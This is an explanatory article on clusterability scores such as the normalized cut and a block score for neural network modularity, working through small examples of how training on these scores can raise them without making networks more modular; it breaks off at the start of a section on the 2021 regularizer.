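# Clusterability regularizers and Goodhart's law: what happens when neural networks are trained on a modularity score

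## What clusterability scores measure and why researchers train on them

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A program computes a loss, which measures how badly the network does its task, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

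A clusterability score measures how well a network's neurons divide into groups, called clusters, with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. Some researchers compute the score only for networks trained in the ordinary way. Others add it to the loss as a clusterability regularizer, so that gradient descent improves the score along with performance on the task. Training on the score runs into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people chose it for once they make it a target.

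Researchers wanted networks to form clusters because they hoped to understand them one part at a time. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, pointed out that an analyst can inspect each module of a modular system separately, then combine the findings to understand the whole. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, expected that interpretability "may become much easier" if a network can be split into smaller modules. The usual alternative is to trace circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a particular function, through the entire model. This is hard in large models because the circuits are complicated and the network represents more features than it has neurons. Studying a module in isolation is feasible only if it interacts very little with the other modules, as Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) noted in *Studying Cross-cluster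 Modularity in Neural Networks*, and a clusterability score measures how well a network meets that condition.

### From a network to a graph

The scores come from graph theory, so researchers first turn the network into a weighted graph, a set of nodes with edges between them and a number on each edge. For a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind of network, Filan and colleagues make every neuron a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. Two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. They leave out neurons that have lost all their connections through pruning, which deletes most of the weights from a trained network. They also leave out biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums.

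Convolutional networks process images with small sliding filters. In the graph of such a network, each node is a hidden-layer channel, which is the output of one filter. The weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the slice of the filter that maps one channel to the other. If there is batch normalization (a rescaling step) between layers, Filan and colleagues fold its scaling into the network's weights.

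This construction ignores whether a weight is positive or negative, and it counts two connections as strong even if their effects always cancel. The graph also contains no information about the data. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) therefore tried a second kind of graph in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, where the edge between two neurons is the squared rank correlation of their activations over a set of inputs. One network can have several graphs, and these may produce different clusters.

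The running example is a very small network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, and two outputs, y1 and y2. Each hidden neuron is a ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. All eight weights equal 1 and there are no biases, so both outputs equal 2 · max(0, x1 + x2). The network's graph has six nodes and eight edges of weight 1.

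### The normalized cut

The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges. The volume of a group of neurons, vol(X), is the sum of their degrees. For a division of the network into clusters X1 to Xk, let W(Xi, rest) be the total weight of the edges that leave cluster Xi. The normalized cut, or n-cut, is then

n-cut = W(X1, rest) / vol(X1) + … + W(Xk, rest) / vol(Xk).

A low n-cut means the network is clusterable. In the running example, the inputs and outputs have degree 2 and the hidden neurons have degree 4. If x1, h1 and y1 form one cluster and x2, h2 and y2 form the other, each cluster has volume 8 and four edges run between them, so the n-cut is 4/8 + 4/8 = 1. No division into two clusters has a lower n-cut. Six divisions tie at this value, including one that groups both inputs with h1 and both outputs with h2. The tie suggests that the network has no natural parts.

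If we delete the diagonal connections, only x1–h1–y1 and x2–h2–y2 remain. No edge crosses between the clusters, so the n-cut is 0. The network also computes a different function, with y1 = max(0, x1) and y2 = max(0, x2).

Dividing by volume matters because, without it, the cut with the least weight often separates a single weakly attached neuron from the rest. In the n-cut, a lone neuron adds a full 1 to the sum because all of its weight leaves its cluster. *Bounded Graph Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists the measures in this family: the plain minimum cut, RatioCut, which normalizes by the number of nodes, and Ncut, which normalizes by edge weight. Another common score, Newman's modularity Q, compares the weight inside the groups with the weight expected there by chance.

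Raw n-cut values are hard to interpret, but Filan and colleagues relate them to a probability. We split every edge into two stubs, one at each end, and give each stub the weight of the whole edge. We then pick one of the k clusters at random, and one of its stubs with probability proportional to weight. The n-cut divided by k is the probability that this stub belongs to an edge leading out of the cluster. In the running example, this probability is one half.

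Filan and colleagues mostly used 12 clusters. Their MLPs, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, so a stub led out of its cluster about 86% of the time. After training on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and pruning away 90% of the weights, the average n-cut was 8.88, or 74%. That is a real drop, but most of the connection weight still ran between clusters. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". It also noted that multiplying all the weights by the same constant doesn't change the n-cut, and that its definition differs from the standard one by a factor of 2, so values from different papers may not be directly comparable.

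### Spectral clustering

An n-cut belongs to a particular division into clusters, and someone has to find that division. Finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for large graphs. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which solves an easier, relaxed version of the problem:

1. Write the edge weights as a matrix A and the degrees as a diagonal matrix D, and form the graph Laplacian L = D − A. Divide each row by the degree of its neuron to get the normalized Laplacian.
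2. Compute the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and those with small eigenvalues tend to assign similar numbers to neurons with heavy edges between them.
3. Treat the k numbers that each neuron has received as its coordinates in a k-dimensional space.
4. Run k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into k groups around k centres. The groups are the clusters.

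On the running example with only straight connections, the two smallest eigenvalues are both 0, and their eigenvectors are constant along each chain. The three neurons of each chain therefore land on the same point, and k-means easily separates the chains. With all eight weights at 1, the second-smallest eigenvalue is 1 and has four independent eigenvectors, which don't favor one division over another. That eigenvalue is also a lower bound on the two-way n-cut, so 1 is the lowest n-cut possible. Filan and colleagues later used this link between eigenvalues and cuts to build a regularizer.

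What they call the n-cut of a network is the n-cut of the clusters this procedure returns. The true minimum may be lower.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses a close variant, which rescales each neuron's input weights to unit length and then takes absolute values.

### The shuffle test

A network can have a lower n-cut, and so count as more clusterable, simply because of its mix of large and small weights, however they are arranged. For example, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on images of random noise with random labels. The networks failed to learn, and their accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes. Their average n-cut still fell from 10.29 before pruning to 9.34 after.

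The shuffle test compares a trained network's n-cut with the n-cuts of 50 shuffled copies, each clustered separately. Each copy has the same weights in each layer as the original, but randomly rearranged within the layer, so a difference in n-cut must come from their arrangement. For convolutional networks, the test shuffles the edge weights between channels after the graph is built. Filan and colleagues report a one-sided p-value, which is just below 0.02 when the network has a lower n-cut than all 50 copies, and a Z-score, which is the network's distance from the copies' average n-cut in standard deviations.

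The noise-trained networks fail this test because their shuffles averaged 9.33, practically the same as the networks did. The pruned MNIST networks pass it, averaging 8.88 while their shuffles averaged 9.18. That gap is nearly ten standard deviations, and all five networks had a lower n-cut than every shuffle. In a stricter version, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the non-zero weights, which keeps the pattern of surviving connections intact, and the trained networks they examined still had lower n-cuts than their shuffles.

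A network's absolute clusterability is its n-cut, with lower values meaning more clusterable. Relative clusterability compares that n-cut with those of copies of the network whose weights have been shuffled. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Without pruning, MLPs trained on MNIST with an L1 penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values had an average n-cut of 9.06, against 10.02 for networks trained without the penalty, so they were more clusterable in absolute terms. But their shuffled copies averaged 6.50, so the trained networks were much less clusterable than random arrangements of the same weights.

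The test is less informative when the network is too small. In the running example with straight connections only, 14 of the 36 ways to place the two 1s and two 0s of each layer produce two unconnected pieces with an n-cut of 0. That is the best possible score, but it is common in a network this small. The result also depends on the number of clusters. Filan and colleagues got similar results with 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters, but with 2 clusters, none of their pruned MLPs scored better than all of its shuffles.

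### The block score C

Golechha and colleagues use a simpler score that applies to a single weight matrix. Assign the neurons on the input side of the matrix to k clusters, and do the same on the output side. Then

C = (sum of squared weights between neurons of the same cluster) / (sum of all squared weights).

If C is 1, no connection runs between clusters, and the matrix splits into separate blocks when its rows and columns are sorted by cluster. With k clusters of equal size, the blocks contain 1/k of the entries, so a partition chosen without looking at the weights gives a C of about 1/k. In the running example with two clusters, C is 0.5 for both matrices when all weights equal 1, and 1 when only the straight connections remain.

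C is closely related to the n-cut. If the clusters have equal volume and C uses absolute weights instead of squared ones, it becomes the share of weight inside clusters, which equals 1 − n-cut/k. Squaring gives large weights more influence, so one connection of weight 3 between clusters counts as much as nine of weight 1 in C, but only as much as three in the n-cut.

The two scores also differ in how the clusters are chosen. The n-cut is used with an algorithm that searches for the best division of a trained network, while C can be computed for any division, including one fixed before training. This affects how to interpret the chance level. Golechha and colleagues trained a network normally on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, then ran a clustering algorithm on it. They got a C of about 0.6 for two clusters, against a chance level of 0.5, and concluded that the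 clusters were highly enmeshed. If anything, this comparison overstates how modular the network is, because clusters that an algorithm has fitted to the weights will usually score above 1/k even when the weights are random.

### From measuring to training

By either score, ordinary training leaves networks far from separable. Researchers who want clean clusters have to train for them, most directly by including the score in the loss. Golechha and colleagues minimize the usual task loss minus λ times C, where λ sets how much task performance the training may give up for a better score. C works well in a loss because it changes smoothly with the weights and takes little compute. Measures that rely on sampling or discrete choices don't provide a gradient for training to follow. The n-cut has the same problem because its clusters come from k-means, so Filan and colleagues instead penalized eigenvalues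 of the normalized Laplacian.

Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define the effect as what happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four variants. They write about metrics in general, so applying their work to clusterability scores is an inference.

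- Regressional: whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for the gap between proxy and goal. This applies to any score, and most plainly when a researcher trains many networks and keeps the one with the best value.
- Extremal: optimization pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. It could well apply, since a regularizer can drive C from around 0.6 to nearly 1, a range in which nobody finds ordinary networks.
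- Causal: an intervention changes or cuts the link between proxy and goal. One subtype, metric manipulation, sets the metric directly and leaves the goal untouched. This fits gradient descent best, because the score is a function of the weights and the weights are exactly what gradient descent changes. Filan and colleagues foresaw one such route, a rescaling of weights that improves the score and leaves the network's function as it was.
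- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the metric. Gradient descent is not an agent with goals of its own, so this variant does not apply to the basic case.

All four assume that the proxy tracked the goal to begin with. When Filan and colleagues built their regularizer, they said they hoped a low n-cut would go with a readable network, but they had not measured the correlation. If a high-scoring network turns out to be no easier to read, the optimization may have broken the link, or the link may have been weak or absent from the start. Telling these apart requires looking at ordinary networks as well as regularized ones.

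### Three meanings of "modular"

It also requires saying what the score should have tracked, which is hard because people use the word "modular" for three different claims.

The first, structural modularity, is that few or weak connections run between the groups. The n-cut and C measure only this. The 2020 version of Filan's work used "clusterable" and "modular" more or less interchangeably, although it also said that the layers of a neural network are not modular in the dictionary sense, because they lack "specific legible functionality". The 2021 version calls clusterability a graph-theoretic analog to modularity.

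The second claim, functional specialization, is that different groups do different parts of the task. This does not follow from the first claim. In the running example with only straight connections, if x1 and x2 always carry the same value, the two chains are completely separate but do the same job. Establishing specialization requires running the network, for instance with one group silenced to see which outputs get worse. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) reports Q for the connections and separate indices for how differently two groups of neurons respond to inputs and correlate with outputs. Even when function is measured, there may be more than one right grouping. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange et al.) found little agreement between clusters based on upstream information (about the inputs) and clusters based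 on downstream information (about the outputs).

The third claim is that a person can follow what a group computes. *NeurCAM* (2024) adopts a 2019 definition by Murdoch and colleagues, under which a model is modular if a user can interpret a meaningful portion of its prediction process independently of the rest. Murdoch and colleagues treat simulability, which means that a person can work through the entire decision in their head, as a separate and stronger property. Hod and colleagues ask for something between the second claim and the third. They call a network locally specialized if its parts perform sub-tasks that a human can comprehend. They note that testing this directly would require a human in the loop, which is slow, so they measure two proxies: importance, the loss of performance when a group is removed, and coherence, how consistently the neurons of a group respond to the same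 features of the input. These are only proxies because a cluster of several thousand neurons could be indispensable for recognizing ships, and respond to little else, without anyone being able to say how it recognizes them.

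## How a network can score well without becoming modular

The n-cut and C depend only on a network's weights, and many different sets of weights compute the same function. A regularizer can therefore improve the score by changing the weights without changing the function. Other changes to the weights improve the score and alter the function but leave the network just as hard to divide into modules. Small networks built by hand demonstrate all of these ways to score well without becoming more modular, but whether gradient descent finds a given one is an empirical question.

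### Rescaling a neuron

For any positive number c, a ReLU satisfies max(0, c · z) = c · max(0, z). Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by c therefore multiplies its output by c. Dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels this change, so the network still computes the same function.

In the running example, where all eight weights are 1, suppose h1 is rescaled with c = 10 and h2 with c = 1/10. The weights into h1 become 10 and those out of it 0.1, while the weights into h2 become 0.1 and those out of it 10. Both outputs still equal 2 · max(0, x1 + x2). One of the six divisions that tied at an n-cut of 1 has x1, x2 and h1 in one cluster and h2, y1 and y2 in the other. The four edges between these clusters now weigh 0.1 each, and each cluster has a volume of 40.4, so the n-cut falls to 0.4/40.4 + 0.4/40.4, or about 0.02. In general, rescaling h1 with c and h2 with 1/c gives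 this division an n-cut of 2/(c² + 1), which approaches 0 as c grows.

These clusters are useless as modules because one contains both inputs and the other contains both outputs, so everything the network computes has to pass between them. The four edges between the clusters hold about 1% of the total weight, but deleting those edges makes both outputs 0 for every input.

Filan and colleagues foresaw this route. They reasoned that a network with more weights close to zero is easier to cut, so training on clusterability would induce such rescalings, even though these don't make the network more modular "in any real sense". Their regularizer therefore corrects for this after every gradient step. For each hidden neuron, the program computes the norm of the incoming weights and the bias (the square root of the sum of their squares), rescales them so that the norm is √2, and rescales the outgoing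 weights by the inverse factor. Filan and colleagues chose √2 to keep the benefits of He initialization, a standard way of setting the starting weights of ReLU networks.

On the rescaled example, the correction restores the original weights. The weights into h1 are (10, 10), with a norm of 10√2, so the program divides them by 10 to bring the norm to √2 and multiplies the outgoing weights by 10. For h2 it does the reverse. All eight weights are 1 again, and the n-cut returns to 1. The original weights return exactly because (1, 1) has norm √2. For other networks the result may differ from the starting weights, but every rescaled version of a network has the same weights after the correction, so rescaling cannot reduce the regularizer's penalty.

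The shuffle test would not do the same job. Suppose a network has 64 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and 64 outputs, with all weights equal to 1, and we then scale half the hidden neurons by 10 and the other half by 1/10. The n-cut is 0.02, as in the small example. Shuffling scatters the large and small weights across each layer, so they no longer line up neuron by neuron. The n-cuts of the shuffled copies rise to between 0.8 and 1, so the original network would pass the test easily even though all its neurons do the same thing.

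### Rescaling and the block score

The same trick works on C, but rescaling can change only how much each hidden neuron counts. For a given weight matrix, C is the average share of a hidden neuron's squared weights that lies inside its own cluster, with each neuron weighted by its total squared weight. In the running example every share is one half, so C stays at 0.5 in both matrices no matter how h1 and h2 are rescaled.

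A small change to the weights removes this protection. Let h1 receive only x1, with weight 1, and let h2 receive both inputs with weight 1. Let y1 receive only h1, and y2 both hidden neurons, again with weight 1. The clusters are x1–h1–y1 and x2–h2–y2. Each matrix has three non-zero weights, two of them inside a cluster, so C is 2/3 for both. On the input side h1 is the tidy neuron, with all of its weight inside its cluster, and on the output side h2 is. Scale h1 by 10 and h2 by 1/10, and the tidy connections dominate both matrices:

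C = (100 + 0.01) / (100 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.9999.

The function is unchanged, and y2 still depends on x1 by two routes. Fixing the incoming norms at √2 works here too, because C is then 0.75 for both matrices, whether or not the network was rescaled first.

Rescaling can raise C even more when C covers only one matrix between two hidden layers, because the neurons on both sides can then be rescaled, with the compensating changes made in matrices that C does not cover. For example, a two-by-two matrix of ones has a C of 0.5. Multiplying the outgoing weights of one neuron on the input side by 10, and the incoming weights of the output-side neuron in the same cluster by 10, changes the four weights to 100, 10, 10 and 1. The 100 and the 1 are inside clusters, so C rises to 0.98. With a factor of 100, it rises to 0.9998. This works for any matrix with at least one non-zero weight inside a cluster.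 It was possible in the CIFAR-10 network of Golechha and colleagues, where the clustered matrix connects two hidden layers of 64 neurons each.

Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, discourages such rescalings. In the three-weight example, the sum rises from 6 to about 200. Whether the penalty is strong enough to prevent this depends on λ. With λ = 20, the smaller of the two values that Golechha and colleagues give, the improvement in the two scores lowers the loss by about 13.3. An L2 penalty of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which Filan and colleagues used in their ordinary training runs, would add only about 0.01. A milder rescaling by 3 lifts C to 0.988 and raises the sum of squares to only 18.4, so even a much larger penalty might not prevent it.

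*Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) uses an earlier form of C. Neither that paper nor the 2025 one describes a correction for rescaling. The 2025 paper lists weight decay only for a small transformer trained on modular addition, and the image classifiers in both papers are ReLU networks without biases, whose weights can be rescaled without changing their predictions. This doesn't show that their high scores came from rescaling. Testing that would require fixing the norms of the trained networks and recomputing C.

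### Signed weights that cancel

The earlier score had a simpler flaw. In 2024 Golechha and colleagues defined it as the sum of the weights inside clusters divided by the sum of all weights, and the published formula uses the weights with their signs, neither squared nor made absolute. Consider a matrix in which both weights inside clusters are 1 and the two weights between clusters are +5 and −5. The score is

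(1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 5 − 5) = 1,

which is supposed to mean that nothing runs between the clusters. In fact each hidden neuron responds five times as strongly to the other cluster's input as to its own. If the −5 becomes −6, the score is 2, so it isn't even a proper fraction.

The 2025 version squares the weights, so the first matrix gets a C of 2/52, or about 0.04, which describes it correctly. Golechha and colleagues consider it an advantage that the terms in the new measure cannot cancel. The 2024 paper reports a clusterability of 0.99 after training, but if its code used the formula as printed, that number alone doesn't establish that the connections between clusters were weak.

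### Small detached groups

Filan and colleagues accidentally found another way for a network to score well without becoming modular. Some of the MLPs they trained with an L2 penalty had an n-cut close to zero, apparently because small groups of neurons were effectively disconnected from the rest. They retrained until the n-cut was well above zero, because they felt that the low values didn't reflect the bulk of the network.

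The same effect appears if we add two neurons to the running example, an input x3 and a hidden neuron h3, joined to each other by a weight of 0.001 and to nothing else. We make this pair one cluster and the original six neurons the other. No edge leaves either cluster, so the n-cut is 0/0.002 + 0/16 = 0. The original six neurons are as entangled as before, but the edges between them don't raise the n-cut because they all lie within one cluster. The same method would work on the MLPs that Filan and colleagues trained on MNIST, which have 1,818 neurons including inputs and outputs. With 12 clusters, 11 detached pairs would bring the n-cut to 0 and leave the other 1,796 neurons in a single cluster.

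Dividing by volume deters cuts around a lone neuron, but not around a detached pair of neurons, which adds nothing to the sum. Fixing the norms doesn't help either, since it only raises the pair's weight from 0.001 to √2. Penalizing eigenvalues has the same weakness, because the number of zero eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian is the number of disconnected pieces, whatever their size. Researchers who only measure networks can discard such cases by hand, as Filan and colleagues did, but a training run has no such check, so the loss rewards them.

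C allows clusters of equal size to be fixed in advance, which rules out tiny clusters, but some clusters can still go unused. If all the weights in a matrix are zero except those in one block, C is 1, even though the network has become a smaller network that still isn't divided into modules.

### Connections that the score leaves out

A modularity score covers only the connections included in its calculation. Golechha and colleagues apply C to individual weight matrices, and in the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models they clustered only the matrices that lead into and out of the MLP layers. The attention layers, which move information between the words of a text, could still connect everything. Filan and colleagues leave the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end out of their graphs of convolutional networks.

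Suppose only the first matrix counts toward the score in the running example. If that matrix keeps only its straight connections, x1 to h1 and x2 to h2, and all four weights of the second matrix stay at 1, the first matrix has a C of 1. But both outputs equal max(0, x1) + max(0, x2), so each output depends on both clusters.

A more general construction works for any ReLU network. It adds a layer of the same size after a hidden layer, and each neuron in the hidden layer feeds only its counterpart in the new layer, with weight 1. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the new layer passes them on unchanged and the network computes the same function as before. If counterparts belong to the same cluster, the new matrix has a C of 1. A C of 1 for one matrix is therefore compatible with any function that a ReLU network can compute.

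A network can score well on every weight matrix without being modular if the clusters don't match from one layer to the next. For example, a network could have four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. The first matrix connects inputs 1 and 2 to hidden neurons 1 and 2, and inputs 3 and 4 to hidden neurons 3 and 4. The second matrix connects hidden neurons 1 and 3 to outputs 1 and 2, and hidden neurons 2 and 4 to outputs 3 and 4. Each matrix splits perfectly into two blocks, but every output depends on all four inputs. Golechha and colleagues say that modules several layers deep require the output clusters of one matrix to match the input clusters of the next.

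### Opaque networks side by side

In the constructions so far, the score is wrong about the network's structure or covers too little of it. The score can also be right without the network being any easier to understand. Suppose twelve copies of a network that nobody understands each get their own copy of the input, and their outputs are averaged at the end. The copies share no connections, so with one cluster per copy the n-cut is 0 and C is 1 in every layer. The network really is structurally modular, but all the clusters do the same job, and each is as hard to understand as the original network. Replacing the copies with twelve networks trained for different tasks would add functional specialization, but each cluster would still be opaque.

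Separating a network into parts saves an analyst from tracing connections between them, but each part is easier to understand than an undivided network only if it is also simpler.

### Does block structure simplify the function?

Golechha and colleagues argue that the parts are simpler. One of their two arguments concerns the regions on which a ReLU network is linear. Each ReLU is either on or off for a given input, and the network computes a single linear function as long as no neuron switches. The on/off boundaries therefore divide the input space into regions with one linear function each. A layer of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns. According to Golechha and colleagues, when a layer splits into blocks, the total becomes the sum of the blocks' pattern counts instead of their product, which would make it far smaller.

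This is a mistake because the numbers of patterns multiply when any pattern of one block can occur together with any pattern of another. For example, in a layer of four hidden neurons with biases and two inputs, each neuron switches along a line in the input plane, and four lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 regions. If the layer is split so that two neurons receive only x1 and two receive only x2, the boundaries are two vertical and two horizontal lines, which form a grid of 3 × 3 = 9 regions. Adding the regions of the two blocks would give only 3 + 3 = 6. The proposed formula allows at most 2² + 2² = 8 regions for this layer, which is also fewer than the actual 9.

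Block structure reduces the number of regions, but by much less than the argument implies. With 64 hidden neurons and two inputs, splitting the network into two equal blocks with one input each lowers the maximum from 2,081 regions to 33 × 33 = 1,089. Adding the blocks' regions instead of multiplying them would give 33 + 33 = 66.

The sum measures how much an analyst has to read. The nine regions of the small grid come from combining three linear pieces in x1 with three in x2, so an analyst who knows these six pieces knows the whole layer. This is the ordinary benefit of separable parts, but if a later layer combines the blocks, the analyst has to consider the combinations again.

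The other argument is about features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. These directions need to be nearly at right angles to each other so that the features barely interfere. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about mapping points into fewer dimensions, implies that the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Golechha and colleagues conclude that a layer of n neurons can represent about eⁿ features, and that splitting it into blocks of n1 to nk neurons reduces this to e^n1 + … + e^nk. They therefore expect block structure to exponentially shrink the search for sparse autoencoders, which are tools that look for feature directions.

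But the layer still has n neurons after the split, so its activation space has as many nearly orthogonal directions as before. A feature's direction can span more than one block. The one-to-one matrix from the extra-layer construction has a C of 1 and passes on every feature of the previous layer, whatever its direction. The sum would be the right count only if each feature stayed inside a single block, which C doesn't enforce.

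The exponents also leave out a constant. The lemma guarantees that roughly e^(ε²n/8) directions fit, where ε, the allowed interference, is less than 1. For 64 neurons this is below e⁸, or about 3,000, whereas e⁶⁴ is about 6 × 10²⁷. The lemma gives only a lower bound, so a smaller guarantee would not prove that fewer features fit.

### Connections and information

A broader objection to scores of this kind is that a graph of the weights is the wrong object to measure. Parts of a system are modules if they exchange much more information within themselves than with each other, and weights are only loosely related to how much information is exchanged. If the inputs of the running example lie between 0 and 1, x1 + x2 is at most 2, so a bias of −3 keeps h2 from ever switching on and half of the edges carry no information. The n-cut is still 1, because the graph contains neither biases nor data.

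The obvious replacement is mutual information, which measures in bits how much the value of one variable reveals about another. On its own it doesn't work, because neurons can share information without exchanging any. In the version of the running example with only straight connections, if x1 and x2 are always equal and the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally likely, then h1 and h2 share 2 bits although no path connects them. The graphs that Hod and colleagues built from correlations between activations have the same problem. Subtracting the information that both neurons received from the input removes too much. Once the input is known, every activation is fixed, so the remainder is always zero, even where one neuron's computation depends on another's output.

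A possible solution is to intervene. Run the network on its usual data, but set the sending neuron S to values drawn from its own normal distribution, regardless of the input, and observe how the receiving neuron R responds. The information that S sends to R is then

I(S→R) = Σ P(s) · P(r | do(S = s)) · log₂[ P(r | do(S = s)) / P(r) ],

summed over all values s and r, where do(S = s) means that someone has forced S to the value s. Between the two unconnected chains this is 0 bits, as it should be.

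The formula fails on the original running example and has to be changed. Suppose x1 + x2 is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both hidden neurons then have the same value, and y1 is always 0 or 2. Forcing h1 to 0 while h2 is 1 makes y1 equal to 1, which never happens in normal operation, so P(r) is 0 and the formula divides by zero. If P(r) is instead the distribution of y1 under the interventions, h1 sends y1 half a bit. Rescaling h1 by 10 doesn't change this, because h1's larger values are offset by its smaller outgoing weights and its effect on y1 stays the same. So the trick that brought the n-cut down to 0.02 doesn't change this measure.

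It is much harder to use, however, because it requires estimating the distribution of many activations at once. If the distribution of interest is the training data, one can sort activations into, say, ten ranges and count. That is reasonable for two neurons, but a cluster of 16 neurons has 10¹⁶ combinations of ranges, and MNIST has only 60,000 training images. The result also depends on the chosen inputs. Training data is a natural choice because the network was built for it, but a connection that becomes active only on unusual inputs would then count as no connection. Comparing the results with those on random noise would help show how much the choice matters.

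Even with a reliable value for each pair of neurons, training would require combining these values into a score for a whole division and searching for the best division, which takes many extra runs of the network. Counts over ranges also provide no gradient. The graph scores are therefore the practical targets for training, despite the gaps described above.

### What a high score guarantees

Weights of exactly 0 between clusters are stronger evidence of modularity than very small ones, because rescaling can shrink a non-zero weight but cannot make it 0. If C is 1 for a matrix, every weight between its clusters is 0. This separation holds for every input, whereas findings from activations hold only for the inputs tested. If all the matrices have a C of 1, the clusters match from layer to layer, and no connections run outside the scored matrices, then the network consists of k separate networks.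 Changing the inputs of one cluster or silencing it cannot affect the outputs of another. An n-cut of 0 also guarantees that no connection in the graph crosses between clusters, but those clusters could be halves of the network or stray pairs of neurons.

The guarantee weakens quickly as C falls below a perfect score. Because C uses squares, a C of 0.99 allows the weights between clusters to have a norm equal to 10% of the norm of the whole matrix. C also limits these weights relative to the whole matrix, not relative to the other weights into the same neuron. In the example that reached 0.9999, the weight from x1 to h2 was 0.1, but it made up half of the weight into h2, and the next layer multiplied the output of h2 by 10.

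Fixing the norms rules out that case, but individual neurons can still be exceptions. In a layer of 64 neurons whose incoming weights all have the same norm, one neuron can take all its input from other clusters and C can still be 63/64, or about 0.984. An analyst who studied the clusters one at a time would miss everything that passes through that neuron.

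## Training for a lower n-cut: the 2021 regularizer and initialization

Filan and colleagues tried two ways of making networks more clusterable: adding a penalty to the loss at every training step, and changing the random starting weights once before ordinary training. They concluded that both methods work in MLPs with little drop in accuracy. Their tables support a narrower claim about the penalty, and the success of the changed starting weights casts doubt on the n-cut score.

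### Why the n-cut cannot go straight into the loss

Gradient descent cannot optimize the n-cut directly, because k-means assigns each neuron entirely to one cluster. A small change in a weight usually leaves every neuron in its cluster, but occasionally it moves one abruptly to another. A program could hold the clusters fixed and differentiate the n-cut of that division, but training would then leave out every other division, including better ones.

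The eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian offer a way around this. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) derives the connection in three steps:

1. For each cluster Xi, write a vector hi with the entry 1/√vol(Xi) for every neuron in the cluster and 0 for every other neuron. For any vector z, the product zᵀLz is a sum over all edges of the edge's weight times the squared difference between the values of z at its two ends. Edges inside or outside the cluster contribute nothing to hiᵀLhi, and edges that leave it contribute their weight divided by vol(Xi). So hiᵀLhi = W(Xi, rest)/vol(Xi), and adding this up over the clusters gives the n-cut.
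2. Minimizing the sum over vectors of this form is the NP-hard problem. The relaxed problem allows any real entries, as long as the vectors keep the length they had and stay at right angles to each other, with each neuron counted in proportion to its degree.
3. The minimum of the relaxed problem is λ1 + … + λk, the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues.

Every actual division into clusters is also a candidate in the relaxed problem, so no division has an n-cut below λ1 + … + λk. The eigenvalues also change smoothly with the weights, except where two of them are equal.

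In the running example, suppose the straight connections have weight 1 and the diagonal ones have weight 0.5. The division into x1–h1–y1 and x2–h2–y2 cuts four edges with a total weight of 2, and each cluster has volume 6, so the n-cut is 2/6 + 2/6, or about 0.67. The two smallest eigenvalues are 0 and 0.67. Their sum equals the n-cut, so the bound is exact here, and lowering the second eigenvalue is the same as lowering the n-cut.

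### What a low eigenvalue guarantees

This bound shows only that a low n-cut requires low eigenvalues. A regularizer depends on the converse, that low eigenvalues lead to a low n-cut, and Filan and colleagues relied on the Cheeger inequalities for this.

The expansion of a group of neurons is W(X, rest)/vol(X), the same fraction that the n-cut adds up. Let ρ(k) be the smallest number for which the graph contains k separate groups, none with an expansion above that number. Cheeger's inequality covers two groups:

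λ2/2 ≤ ρ(2) ≤ √(2λ2).

Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2011), in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities*, extended it to any number of groups:

λk/2 ≤ ρ(k) ≤ C · k² · √λk,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the graph. Filan and colleagues inferred that penalizing the k-th eigenvalue should produce a low n-cut for k clusters.

The right-hand side gives a weak guarantee. An expansion is never above 1, so the inequality for two groups is informative only when λ2 is below 0.5. In the running example with diagonal weights of 0.5, it limits ρ(2) to 1.15, while the true value is 0.33. The factor k² makes the bound much looser for more groups. If C were 1, the bound would be informative only when λ4 is below 1/256 for four groups, and only when λ12 is below about 1/20,000 for twelve. *Spectral bounds of multi-way Cheeger constants via cyclomatic number*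 (2024) notes that these upper bounds can become trivial for large k, and Lee and colleagues note that some dependence on k is unavoidable.

Spectral clustering may also miss a good division. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* describes ladder-shaped graphs with some of the rungs missing. Cutting two edges would split these graphs into equal halves, but unnormalized spectral clustering cuts lengthwise through all the remaining rungs. The inequalities are therefore a reason to try the penalty, but only an experiment can show whether it lowers the n-cut.

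### From the eigenvalue to the weights

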